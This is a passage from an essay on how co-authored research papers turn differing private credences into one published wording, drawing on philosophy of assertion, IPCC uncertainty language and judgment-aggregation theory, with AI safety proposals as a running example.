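One reply is that authors who doubt a claim should hedge it. Buckwalter (2023), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, describes two researchers with the same imperfect evidence that the universe is a computer simulation. One publishes "we live in a simulation". The other, who wants more evidence, can publish that the evidence strongly suggests it. Plakias doubts that hedged claims get as much attention, and adds that hedging correctly takes confidence in one's own judgement. Her example is Rayna, an insecure graduate student who publishes a sound argument at her adviser's urging and defends it because her job depends on it, though she never has much faith in it. If Rayna hedged until the text matched her credence, the paper would understate a good argument, so a gap between wording and belief may mean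 that the belief is badly calibrated.

Plakias points to experiments by Melnikoff and Strohminger, which indicate that people assigned to defend a position become more convinced of it and worse at seeing its flaws. If a team surveyed a year after publication reports firm belief in its method, it may have acquired some of that belief by writing the paper.

### Endorsement

Fleisher agrees that authors may publish some claims, though not all, without believing them. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, he describes endorsement, an attitude he thinks researchers should have towards their favoured theories. Someone who endorses a theory is typically ready to assert it, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it and plans research around it. They stick with it through setbacks unless they know it is false, and they do all this to advance inquiry. Endorsement doesn't require a credence above 50%. Fleisher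 imagines giving a talk in which he asserts a theory of justification without qualification, and then saying over drinks that he is about 40% confident in it.

Endorsement needs less evidence than belief because other reasons can support it. A theory may be easy to test, suggest new experiments, or be one that nobody else is working on. The last is a good reason to pursue a theory, though Fleisher says it is, if anything, a reason to doubt it. He cites Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who pursued the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers when the consensus was that it was false, and turned out to be right.

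Fleisher limits this permission to advocacy claims, which offer an answer to an open question and which an author expects others to debate. An author ought to believe an evidential claim, such as an experimental result, which other researchers will take on trust as fact. In a safety proposal, "the monitor caught 80% of the planted errors" would be evidential, while "this method is a promising route to overseeing more capable systems" looks much more like advocacy. On Fleisher's view, an author who gives the method a 10% chance of scaling could sincerely write the second sentence, but would need to believe the first.

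Plakias objects that the same sentence can serve both as a proposal for debate and as a report of a finding. A student may take on trust a claim that a specialist would dispute, and what counts as controversial changes over time. Co-authorship adds a complication that neither philosopher discusses, because one author may offer a sentence for debate while another approves it as a finding.

### The argument from how science works

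The philosophers Dang and Bright (2021) defend a broader claim than Plakias, and do so for science. They hold that the main conclusion of a scientific paper may be false, poorly supported by the total evidence and not believed by its author, without the author having done anything wrong in publishing it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Science progresses when researchers pursue rival ideas at the same time and tell one another what they find. Rival conclusions can't all be true, so a rule that allowed only true conclusions would stop the process.
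2. New conclusions on hard problems often turn out wrong. A researcher who weighs that record, along with the existing literature, may find that the total evidence is against their own conclusion. A rule requiring justification by the total evidence would therefore also block much useful work.
3. A researcher who reasons well about this will often not believe the conclusion. A rule requiring belief would then reward people for being ignorant of science's record, or for thinking themselves exempt from it, and no good rule should do that.

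They propose a different standard, that the author would be justified in believing the conclusion if their only evidence were the new study, properly done, and the earlier work the field expects them to have read. A paper can meet this standard even if other evidence leads its author to think the conclusion is probably false.

Their main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 he argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays consist of material particles, at one point writing that the proof for gamma rays carried over "almost surely" to X-rays. In a private letter of 1910 he called his theory the best model available and said he had "no right to claim more". The theory was wrong, but it stimulated much research. Buckwalter reads the same letter the other way, because in saying he had no right to claim more, Bragg seems to acknowledge that one should claim only what one believes.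 Some of Bragg's papers also contained hedges. We can't tell from the letter which reading is right, but Bragg, who had no co-authors to satisfy, sounded surer in some published statements than he did in private.

The third premise seems to me the most open to challenge, because an author can believe a weaker conclusion.

Someone who doubts that X causes Y may still be quite sure that the data from one study support the claim, and could say that instead. Dang and Bright recognise this option but set it aside, since they care more about which ideas other scientists take up and test than about the exact phrasing. But the phrasing matters a great deal to a reader trying to judge an author's confidence.

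### What a group can believe

A rule that authors must believe what they publish is harder to follow when a paper has more than one author. Buckwalter, who defends the rule for a paper's central claims, uses the term "incredulous collaboration" for a published paper whose core claims at least one co-author does not believe. Buckwalter expects such papers to be fairly rare, because researchers who disagree on the main point are unlikely to keep working together until publication. Where co-authors do disagree, they should weaken the claim until they all think the evidence supports it.

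Horton's survey doesn't refute this, since his contributors disagreed mainly about importance and implications, which a central claim may not mention. But the recommended fix can leave readers knowing little about how optimistic most of the team is. If five authors are 80% sure that a method works and the sixth is 30% sure, all six can believe that it "may" work, so a paper that makes only this claim satisfies the belief rule.

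Buckwalter also considers another defence, that the belief could belong to the group. The best-known account of group belief comes from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (a different Gilbert from the sociologist). On her account, a group believes something when its members jointly commit themselves to upholding it as a body. Once every member has let the others know that they are willing to let the claim stand as the group's view, each owes it to the others to speak accordingly. A member who contradicts the claim in the group's name lets the others down, but any member can still say "personally, I doubt it". None of this requires any member to believe the claim. Other philosophers, including Wray, prefer to call this attitude acceptance rather than belief, because the group can adopt it by choice and for practical reasons.

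This fits the LIGO poll. Members were deciding what the collaboration would say, and the scientist who disliked "direct" could go along with the result while still disagreeing. It also makes sense of the refusals at OPERA, where those who withheld their signatures declined the commitment. If Gilbert is right, "we believe this method is promising" can be true of a team even if no one on the team would say it alone. A reader who takes the sentence as six individual reports would be misreading it, though nothing in the wording rules that reading out.

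### Authors as witnesses

Readers have reason to care about those individual reports because they can't repeat most experiments and rely on authors partly as witnesses to how well things went. Sarıhan (2022), in *Problems with publishing philosophical claims we don’t believe*, argues that authors who hide their doubts usually withhold evidence. If an author doubts a claim because the argument has a gap, the reader would want to know that. Buckwalter makes a similar point about science, where much of what happens in a study goes unreported, and adds that public support for research depends on trust that authors are sincere. Hagner's remark about things that outsiders can't check describes the same dependence from an insider's perspective.

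Plakias replies that readers trust authors to have read the literature and handled their data properly, and that this is different from trusting their opinion of the conclusion. Readers also rely on referees and editors. The reply works better for a philosophical argument, which appears in full in the paper, than for an experiment. At OPERA, the doubts were about things a referee could not inspect, so the opinions of the people who had run the equipment were themselves evidence.

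Fleisher, like Dang and Bright, answers the objection by separating audiences. Specialists know that a bold conclusion in a journal is an invitation to test it, so it deceives nobody. But Fleisher says that people giving policy advice should follow their beliefs and credences, and Dang and Bright exclude statements to policymakers from their argument.

The reply assumes that the two audiences are separate, and Fleisher concedes that sometimes they aren't. An author may write for colleagues who expect advocacy and be read by outsiders who expect testimony. He thinks the benefits of vigorous debate outweigh occasional confusion, which he would address by helping outsiders understand how academic argument works. His position is reasonable for theories of justification, where little happens if an outsider takes a conference talk too literally, but less so for a safety proposal posted online,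 which an official may read as expert advice on whether a method is reliable.

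## What do climate assessments show about confidence written by committee?

Governments get much of their expert advice on climate change from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a committee that two United Nations bodies set up in 1988 to review the research. It now has 195 member countries. The IPCC publishes consensus reports, which are assessments of evidence that a group issues in its own name after rounds of drafting and review. It gives its authors written rules for expressing how sure they are and eventually releases their drafts. Some of its early predictions are also old enough to compare with what happened. Few AI safety papers come with written confidence rules, public drafts, or predictions that can be checked this way.

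### How the IPCC writes a report

*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team writes each chapter of a climate assessment. Contributing authors supply text, data and figures, lead authors combine them and deal with reviewers' comments, and coordinating lead authors keep the chapter complete and consistent. At least two review editors oversee each chapter.

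Outside experts review the first draft. Experts and governments review the second, along with a draft of the Summary for Policymakers, a much shorter text that most officials and journalists rely on. Governments then comment in writing on the final draft of the summary. Reviewers submitted 206,478 comments on the sixth assessment, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts. The IPCC keeps the drafts private while the work goes on, then publishes them with the comments and replies.

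Finally, government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line until the participating countries agree on it. According to another IPCC fact sheet (2024), the scientists are there to make sure that no change contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments endorse the chapters as a whole, without bargaining over each line. The wording of the chapters therefore comes mainly from discussion among scientists, while the wording of the summary also reflects bargaining among governments.

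### Two scales for being sure

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines the two scales on which IPCC authors express certainty. One of them, the confidence scale, has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". To choose a level for a finding, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Agreement means how far different lines of evidence support the same conclusion, not how many authors voted for it. More evidence and more agreement should raise the level, but there is no formula, so two teams could give the same combination different levels. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that nobody should read these levels as probabilities.

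The likelihood scale does express probabilities. "Very unlikely" means 0–10%, "unlikely" 0–33%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, "likely" 66–100% and "very likely" 90–100%. Other terms cover the extremes, such as "virtually certain" for 99–100%. Because the bands overlap, authors who are 95% sure can write "likely" without breaking the rules. Suppose three authors put the chance of an outcome at 70%, 85% and 97%. All three can honestly agree to "likely", but only the third can agree to "very likely". A reader who sees "likely" can't tell this team from one whose members all said 68%.

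The IPCC calls this vocabulary "calibrated language", which means only that its authors share a scale, not that anyone has shown them to be well calibrated.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay too close to earlier versions. They suggest each author write down an individual assessment before the group starts talking. Those notes would be very close to the private credences a good study of co-authorship needs, but the guidance doesn't require teams to write or publish them.

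Authors have not used the scales consistently. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three special reports that followed the fifth assessment, traces much of the inconsistency to authors interpreting the framework in two fundamentally different ways. The same authors also chose their terms differently in the chapters and in the summaries. The meaning of "high confidence" may therefore vary somewhat from place to place, even before anyone negotiates the wording.

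### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that when climate scientists are wrong, they tend to understate danger, although critics often accuse them of exaggerating it. Brysse and colleagues think this happens because scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and they call the tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

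Some climate projections have been checked against observations. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Temperatures over a similar period were in the upper part of the projected range. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than in any of the models used in the 2007 assessment.

Brysse and colleagues use ozone research to show what can happen to scientists who predict more harm than occurs. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole like the Antarctic one could open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured high levels of chlorine monoxide, a sign that severe ozone loss was possible. But the late winter was warmer than expected, the cloud particles on which key reactions take place did not form, and no hole appeared. A *Washington Times* editorial accused NASA of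 crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until "we have a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

Two of the ozone researchers Brysse and colleagues interviewed described a gap between what was published and what scientists privately believed. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic hole, said in 2009 that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, a contributing author to two IPCC assessments, thought that every report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. If Shanklin is right, the wording was milder than the authors' own beliefs, as the middle form of the claim about negotiation predicts. But he was describing other people's beliefs,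 and Brysse and colleagues had no record of those people's estimates to check his account against.

The West Antarctic ice sheet is the case that bears most directly on committees. If the ice sheet disintegrated, it could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia. When the IPCC was preparing its 2007 assessment, parts of the ice sheet were changing much faster than the models had simulated. The IPCC assumed that the flow of the ice would stay roughly constant and left out any rapid acceleration. That gave a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with a caveat about what was missing. The IPCC could instead have used the models and added caveats, published a range of rough estimates from simpler methods, or presented its figures as a probable lower limit. It reported "no consensus" on Antarctica's long-term future. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published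 estimates as high as two metres.

Brysse and colleagues suggest from this that groups may favour undramatic answers more strongly than individuals do. The evidence for this is thin. The methods behind the higher estimates were new, and the papers describing them missed the IPCC's deadline, although the writing team had seen some of the findings. Several authors said in interviews that leaving the estimate out was the best judgement they could make with the information available. Comparing them with individuals who published later, used new methods and did not have to assess the whole literature is unfair.

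The ice sheet case also shows that caution about evidence can leave readers overconfident. The authors kept to what they could calculate, but a reader who missed the caveat and took 0.59 metres as the worst case would have been too sure that the sea would rise no further. Three years later, Mastrandrea and colleagues warned of a similar danger, that groups can settle on ranges that are too narrow.

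### Where the caution might come from

Brysse and colleagues trace the bias mainly to the values of science. Scientists prize restraint and dispassion, and they think the emotion provoked by dramatic results clouds judgement. Standard statistical practice contributes to the bias because it sets a stricter limit on false positives than on missed effects. Political attacks also encourage caution. After the 1995 assessment attributed warming to human activity, industry vilified Ben Santer, the relevant chapter's lead author, and Harris thought this had made later authors more careful.

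Brysse and colleagues use the extinction of the dinosaurs to show that politics can't be the whole explanation. In the 1980s, many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, although no industry had a stake in the answer. This example supports scientific values as an explanation but weakens the case against committees. The geologists were defending their own opinions, so scientists can shy away from dramatic conclusions even when they don't have to agree on a text with colleagues.

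Some of the same researchers studied the group side of the problem in a book, *Discerning Experts*. Oreskes, Oppenheimer and Jamieson summarized it in an essay, which the climate scientist Judith Curry quotes at length in *Re-evaluating the manufacture of the climate consensus*. They write that assessment authors feel a need to speak with a single voice, which they call univocality. Some scientists fear that officials will mistake disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing. Others worry that even willing officials can't act on a mixed message. Authors may also think that all reasonable people agree on facts, so a report with visible disagreements would look like mere opinion.

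As a result, scientists sometimes "only put forward conclusions on which they can all agree", which in effect gives each of them a veto. Together with a belief that conservative statements are safer and a reluctance to give estimates when the data conflict, this can produce what the essay calls "least common denominator" results. Authors may also avoid a difficult subject or leave out experts with a reputation for being controversial. Leaving people out has a different effect from bargaining with them, because a group that chooses members who already agree can write a text that matches what every author believes and still misrepresents the range of opinion in the field.

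Curry, a longstanding critic of the IPCC's search for consensus, welcomed the essay's advice to stop treating agreement as a goal, but she thinks it addresses only half of the problem. Uncertainty about the climate extends in both directions, and she argues that the IPCC has neglected natural processes that could make the outcome either milder or more severe. Her objection points to a gap in the argument from univocality. If a group drops every estimate that some members reject, it should lose both low and high estimates, which would make its range too narrow but not shift it downward. To explain why the IPCC would err in one direction, the argument must also assume some preference against alarming conclusions.

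### Is it the committee or the evidence?

Weak evidence could also explain much of this caution. If the 2007 authors had no reliable way to forecast fast ice loss, "no consensus" may have accurately described what each of them thought. Authors are meant to give low confidence ratings where evidence is poor, so a cautious rating may just mean that they followed the instructions.

The record of under-prediction is also less extensive than it looks. Brysse and colleagues cite several earlier comparisons of predictions with outcomes, but these often examine the same rise in sea level over nearly the same years. Melting ice and warming oceans both raise the sea, so underestimating either usually means underestimating sea level too. Underestimates of all three are therefore fewer than three independent mistakes. People who search for failed predictions after the fact will also find the surprising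 ones first.

Brysse and colleagues concede that some cases went the other way. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, predicted more warming than followed, and its median projection for sea level was too high. Temperature predictions in the next three assessments were about right. On hurricanes, the 2007 assessment judged it "more likely than not" that humans had contributed to an observed increase in intense storms. A group of ten experts with a wide range of views later concluded that the changes might still be natural variation, a weaker claim than the IPCC's. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues mention a worse error in the 2007 assessment that the IPCC's rounds of review didn't catch. It gave a "very likely" rating to the complete melting of Himalayan glaciers by 2035, about three centuries earlier than intended.

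A fairer test would take every numerical projection in a report chosen before anyone knew the outcomes, and compare each one with estimates that the individual authors wrote down at the time. If the individual estimates were higher on average and closer to what happened, the committee would be a plausible cause of the low projections. If they were just as low, the cause would be the evidence or the habits of the field.

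Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted the terms from the IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales in its 2013 report on the physical science of climate change, and found 1,979 for confidence and 1,212 for likelihood. In the policymakers' summary, 59% of the confidence terms were "medium" or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The most certain categories never exceeded 8% in the summaries or in the main text of the chapters. They call this tone "remarkably conservative", and contrast it with the overwhelming scientific agreement that humans are changing the climate. One of them, Corey Bradshaw, went further in the University of Adelaide's *Study shows IPCC is underselling climate change*, saying that the real certainty is "much higher than even the IPCC implies".

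The count doesn't establish that, because it leaves out the claims IPCC authors are surest of. They may state overwhelmingly supported findings as plain facts, without a confidence term, as in "Warming of the climate system is unequivocal." Many of the findings that do carry a term concern details that scientists understand poorly, such as how particles in the air affect clouds. Scientists can be certain that humans are warming the planet and still be unsure about most of those details.

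The count of confidence terms also depends on which ranges a report gives. The 2013 report rated a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) between 1.5 and 4.5°C as "likely" and one below 1°C as "extremely unlikely". Both statements describe the same assessment of climate sensitivity, but the first adds a middling term to the count and the second adds a strong one. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues note that authors most often chose to report "likely" ranges, and they attribute much of the cautious tone to the IPCC's guidelines and the complexity of the subject. They also note that the terms express the collective judgement of the lead authors, not the views of individual contributors or reviewers. Counting the terms therefore can't show whether the lead authors softened what they thought.

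### What governments change

Readers of a policymakers' summary can easily mistake government bargaining for scientific caution. *The Politics of Approval*, a chapter on the final approval session, describes the session as the last chance to shape the report and notes that the approved sentences later appear in ministers' speeches and media coverage. John Houghton, a member of the IPCC's leadership, said in 2007 that nobody had changed the summaries for "political or ideological reasons". Social scientists have increasingly challenged that view, according to *Governmental approval*, another account of the process.

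A change in the 2023 synthesis report is hard to reconcile with Houghton's claim. The draft stated that electricity from solar and wind was "now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". After strong objections from Saudi Arabia, this became a statement that keeping high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than switching to cleaner ones. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* relays this from an Axios analysis of the meeting record. Someone counting hedges could easily attribute the new "may" to the scientists' doubts, although it followed a government's objection.

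The scientists present can block a sentence that contradicts their chapters. They have less reason to object when a true claim is weakened, because the weaker version is usually also true. So their presence probably protects against exaggeration better than it protects against understatement.

Striking examples like this one may not show what governments usually do. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* describes research that compared drafts of the summaries with the approved versions. Most summaries came out longer and clearer, with a few political deletions. In recent assessments, the text grew by 17% to 53%. The word count from the 2013 report is consistent with this, since the average confidence and likelihood ratings were about the same in the policymakers' summary as in the chapters. But an average could hide changes to individual sentences, and it doesn't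 include findings that governments removed.

Governments can also influence a report before the scientists start writing, because they approve its outline. At a plenary in early 2025 on the seventh assessment, some delegations pushed for changes that weakened or removed previously accepted scientific language, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*. Science|Business' *Playing semantics risks undermining climate action* gives an example from annotated versions of the outlines, in which the experts' long heading about moving from "unabated fossil fuels" to electrification and clean energy was shortened to "Energy transitions". Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, said she was concerned that some fundamental scientific terms were missing from the outlines or had become less prominent. A vaguer heading affects what the authors are asked to cover more than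 how sure they will sound, since they can still write a very confident sentence about fossil fuels under "Energy transitions".

Relations were still difficult in October 2025, when the panel met again to work on the assessment plan. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2025) calls the deliberations "lengthy, difficult, and not always fruitful". The scientific work has continued, and the IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft on physical science for 10 August to 2 October 2026. Because the IPCC releases drafts only with the finished report, outsiders can't yet compare versions of the seventh assessment. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is so far mostly meeting reports and journalism, which show more about governments than about how the scientists settle their wording.

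### What readers take the words to mean

Even if a committee agrees on a probability and picks the right word for it, readers may take the word to mean a different probability. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers from a university community to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 assessment, a few of them slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to show the probability they thought the authors meant. Some saw only the sentences, and some could also look up the IPCC's table defining the probability terms. Others saw a numerical range printed beside each term, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

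| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate, no range beside the term | Median estimate, range beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

The volunteers' estimates varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the table of meanings helped only a little. Printing a range in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of estimates outside the IPCC's bands from 53% to 41%.

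Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, extended the exercise from one American campus to 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, puts the number of valid responses at almost 11,000. As before, people in every sample gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that only 27% of people given the IPCC's table of meanings understood the terms as the IPCC meant them, compared with 40% of those who always saw the numerical range beside the term. Budescu told them that people's own opinions of how probable the events were may have affected their answers. If so, the experiments measure what people believe about the climate as well as how they understand the words.

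This misreading can make climate risks seem either smaller or larger. When the IPCC calls more heatwaves "very likely", readers who take that to mean 86% or less will underestimate the danger. One of the test sentences called an abrupt change in a major Atlantic current this century "very unlikely", and a reader who takes that to mean 33% will think a disaster is far more probable than the authors do. A committee that errs on the side of least drama would understate both risks, so readers' errors can either add to its understatement or offset it.

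Budescu recommends printing a percentage range every time one of the terms appears, and letting authors narrow it when they know more, as in "likely (65–75%)". He would also move the boundaries closer to how people ordinarily use the words. With these changes, readers would learn what the authors had agreed on, though not how much they had disagreed.

### Which lessons carry over to AI safety

Some of the IPCC's practices would be useful to six researchers writing a safety proposal. They could each write down a probability before discussing the wording, and put a number beside words like "promising" or "likely". They could also keep their drafts, so that someone could later tell the authors' changes from those an outside body requested. For a company's researchers, the nearest equivalent of government approval is clearance by their employer, and companies don't usually publish the version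 they were asked to clear.

Cautious wording can make readers less worried in a climate assessment but more worried in an AI safety proposal. A climate assessment describes a danger, so weaker wording makes the danger look smaller. A safety proposal describes a possible remedy. If its authors write that a method "may" work when they privately expect it to, they understate its promise, and a reader may conclude that the danger from AI is greater than the authors think. Texts that assess the dangers of AI, such as the international reports modelled on the IPCC's, are a closer parallel to the climate case.

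AI safety researchers also face different incentives from IPCC authors. IPCC authors mostly assess other people's work, and Brysse and colleagues describe public attacks on climate scientists for sounding too alarmed. Researchers who propose a safety method are assessing their own idea, and they may need a funder or an employer to believe in it. This gives them a reason to sound more confident, which could outweigh any preference for undramatic claims. We can't tell from the climate evidence which pressure is stronger.

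It is also unclear whether the IPCC's scales would suit a safety proposal without changes. They work best for a measurable quantity such as sea level, and the preprint *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* describes difficulties in applying them even to climate policies. A proposed safety method is more like a policy than a physical quantity, because whether it works depends partly on how people use it. Researchers also measure sea level every year, which allowed them to discover that the 2001 projection was too low, but they can't check a forecast about overseeing much more capable AI systems until those systems exist.

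## How can one sentence come out of several different beliefs?

The IPCC advises its authors to write down their own assessments before they discuss them. A team that does this still has to turn several numbers into one sentence. Suppose five researchers have developed a method for overseeing AI systems, and privately put its chance of working on much more capable systems at 5%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90%. They want to state that chance in the IPCC's likelihood terms, and for now nobody changes their mind.

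| How they settle the wording | Probability | Words |
|---|---|---|
| The boldest author writes alone | 0.90 | Very likely |
| The most doubtful author vetoes anything stronger than their own view | 0.05 | Very unlikely |
| They take the median | 0.30 | Unlikely |
| They take the mean | 0.41 | About as likely as not |
| They take the geometric mean of the odds | 0.37 | About as likely as not |

The authors' beliefs are the same in every row, yet the words run from one end of the scale almost to the other.

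### Ways of averaging

The median is the middle credence. The mean is the sum of the credences divided by the number of authors:

(0.05 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.60 + 0.90) / 5 = 0.41

For the geometric mean of the odds, the team first converts each credence p into odds, o = p / (1 − p). It then multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

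P = O / (1 + O)

The five odds are about 0.053, 0.25, 0.43, 1.5 and 9. Their product is 0.076, and the fifth root of that is 0.60, which converts to a probability of 0.60 / 1.60, or 0.37.

Extreme opinions affect the averages differently. If the boldest author moves from 90% to 99%, the median stays at 0.30 and the mean rises only to 0.43, but the geometric mean of the odds jumps to 0.49. A team using the geometric mean would give a lot of influence to anyone willing to claim near-certainty.

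There is no agreed best method for combining several people's probabilities into one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, review three: taking the plain mean, taking the geometric mean, and multiplying the probabilities. They think procedural reasons can justify the plain mean, but that only the other two can be justified as ways of getting closer to the truth. They say the choice between those two depends partly on the information behind the opinions.

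Multiplying the five authors' odds without taking a root makes sense if they would all have started at 50% and each has seen separate evidence. The result is a probability of 7%, lower than four of the five credences, because the doubtful authors' evidence adds up. But co-authors have mostly seen the same experiments, so multiplying would usually count the same evidence several times.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for using the plain mean. In its example, one expert gives a claim a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and a listener has no idea which to trust. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If the listener thinks that one expert has the right probability and that each is equally likely to be that expert, 5.5% is correct.

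Few teams are likely to do any of this arithmetic. They will argue about a word until people stop objecting, and the result may resemble one of these rules even though nobody chose that rule.

The veto row is the least realistic in the table because it only allows authors to object to claims that sound too strong. If the author who put the probability at 90% could also object, the team couldn't use "very unlikely" either. None of the IPCC's terms covers both 5% and 90%, so the team would have to write something like "this method may work", which gives no probability.

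### Working backwards from the sentence

A reader sees only the published sentence and has to infer the authors' beliefs from it. Suppose all five authors on a second team put the chance at 41%. If both teams report the mean, they will print the same sentence, even though the first team is deeply divided and the second agrees completely.

In the divided team, one author may know of a flaw that the others have missed, or the 90% author may have seen a result that the others haven't taken into account. A funder could therefore learn more from asking each author for their reasons than from the average of their estimates. In the second team, a funder may learn little from asking a second author.

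The divided team's mean also shows how the middle form of the claim about negotiation could be true. The mean, 41%, is at least eleven percentage points from every author's credence, so it matches nobody's under the ten-point standard used earlier. But whether a text matches someone's belief can depend on how coarse its vocabulary is. "About as likely as not" covers 33% to 66%, so the author with a credence of 60% would have chosen the same phrase when writing alone.

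One remedy is to report the range. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the subject, covers methods that represent a group's opinion with imprecise probabilities, which are sets or ranges of values rather than single numbers. For the divided team, the range would be 5% to 90%. Unlike the single figure of 41%, this range shows readers that the authors disagree.

### When majorities contradict themselves

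Voting on each claim separately can produce a paper that contradicts itself, even though it seems a fair way to avoid averages. Suppose three authors agree that their method will work on more capable systems if and only if the experimental results are both sound and carry over to those systems.

| | The results are sound | The results carry over | The method will work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
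| Author B | Yes | No | No |
| Author C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each author is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces the study of this problem to Kornhauser and Sager, who called it the doctrinal paradox, and to Pettit, who called it the discursive dilemma. It arises in courts, for example when three judges must decide whether a contract imposed a duty and whether the defendant broke it.

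The team could vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. The paper would then state that the method will work, although two of its three authors think it won't. Or the team could vote only on the conclusion, but it would then have to drop or weaken a premise that most members accept. A reader who sees a confident conclusion drawn from two well-supported premises can't tell whether anyone but Author A believes it.

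This problem extends beyond majority voting. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit proved that no procedure for combining yes-or-no judgments can meet all of these reasonable conditions at the same time: counting every member equally, treating every claim by the same standard, and always returning a complete and consistent set of verdicts, whatever consistent opinions the members start with.

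The problem is less severe when authors give probabilities. Suppose each "yes" in the table means 90%, each "no" in the first two columns means 10%, and each author treats the two premises as independent. Author A then gives the conclusion 81%, and B and C give it 9% each. The averages are 63% for each premise and 33% for the conclusion. These averages are consistent with one another, and the reader can see from them that the conclusion is much less secure than either premise.

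### Voting on what to print

Before Bright and Dang defended publishing conclusions one doesn't believe, they and Heesen applied judgment aggregation theory to joint papers in *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers* (2017). They distinguish what a group believes from what it should print. They think a group belief may require some sort of consensus, but a paper doesn't. In a physics collaboration with a thousand members, many can't assess claims outside their own part of the work.

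Bright and colleagues propose that a majority of authors should support each proposition in the finished paper. If the majority's views are inconsistent, as in the table above, the group shouldn't publish. List and Pettit's theorem then doesn't apply, because the group no longer has to reach an answer in every case. Bright and colleagues think scientists already accept that some disagreements are too wide for a paper. They mention a case at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, where nearly a third of about 600 scientists refused to sign a preprint on apparent "ghost" particles.

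The vote can be hypothetical. Authors would still argue as they do now, and the majority standard would apply to what they believed afterward. A team that wanted to hold a real vote could circulate a list of the draft's central claims, collect votes and edit the draft to match.

Bright and colleagues derive the rule from norms that scientists say they accept. One such norm is that a claim's merit doesn't depend on who makes it, which they take to mean that every author's vote counts equally. They therefore reject giving experts the final say on their own sections. The physicist Carlo Rubbia took the opposite view in a dispute within his team, saying that those working on the part in question "have more weight than people who aren't". Bright and colleagues reply that experts should persuade their co-authors in discussion, and that the others will often defer anyway. The reply works less well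 for doubts like those at OPERA, where a physicist's unease about the equipment may have been hard to turn into an argument.

They also considered stricter thresholds. Suppose ten authors print only what at least three quarters of them accept. Eight accept that the results are sound and eight accept that they generalize, but only six may accept both. The paper would then state both premises but not the obvious conclusion. Of the rules that require more than a simple majority, only unanimity always avoids this. Bright and colleagues find unanimity too restrictive for large groups, although they read the medical editors' authorship rules as calling for it.

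A two-author paper meets the majority standard only if both authors support every claim in it. Richard Lewontin said in an interview that Stephen Jay Gould had written most of their famous 1979 paper on evolution, "The Spandrels of San Marco", and that he didn't completely agree with its more polemical sections. Bright and colleagues therefore conclude that Gould should have published it alone. They apply the same standard to themselves, confirming in a note that at least two of the three of them support every proposition in their own paper.

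Suppose the five authors with different credences vote by majority on sentences of the form "the method has at least an x% chance of working". "At least 30%" passes with three votes, and anything higher gets two at most. The vote therefore settles on the median, 30%, and the paper calls success "unlikely".

Voting works less well on a word like "promising". All five authors could sincerely vote for it, and the vote would hide their disagreement. The printed sentence also doesn't show whether it passed by five votes to none or by three to two. Still, a reader who knew that a team followed the rule could infer that most authors accepted each claim in some sense.

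Nobody knows how often existing papers meet the standard. Bright and colleagues suspect that most teams let specialists write their own sections and let co-authors strike out anything they won't assert. They base this on anecdotes and one observer's account of research groups, and they call for research on it.

### Adding hedges one reader at a time

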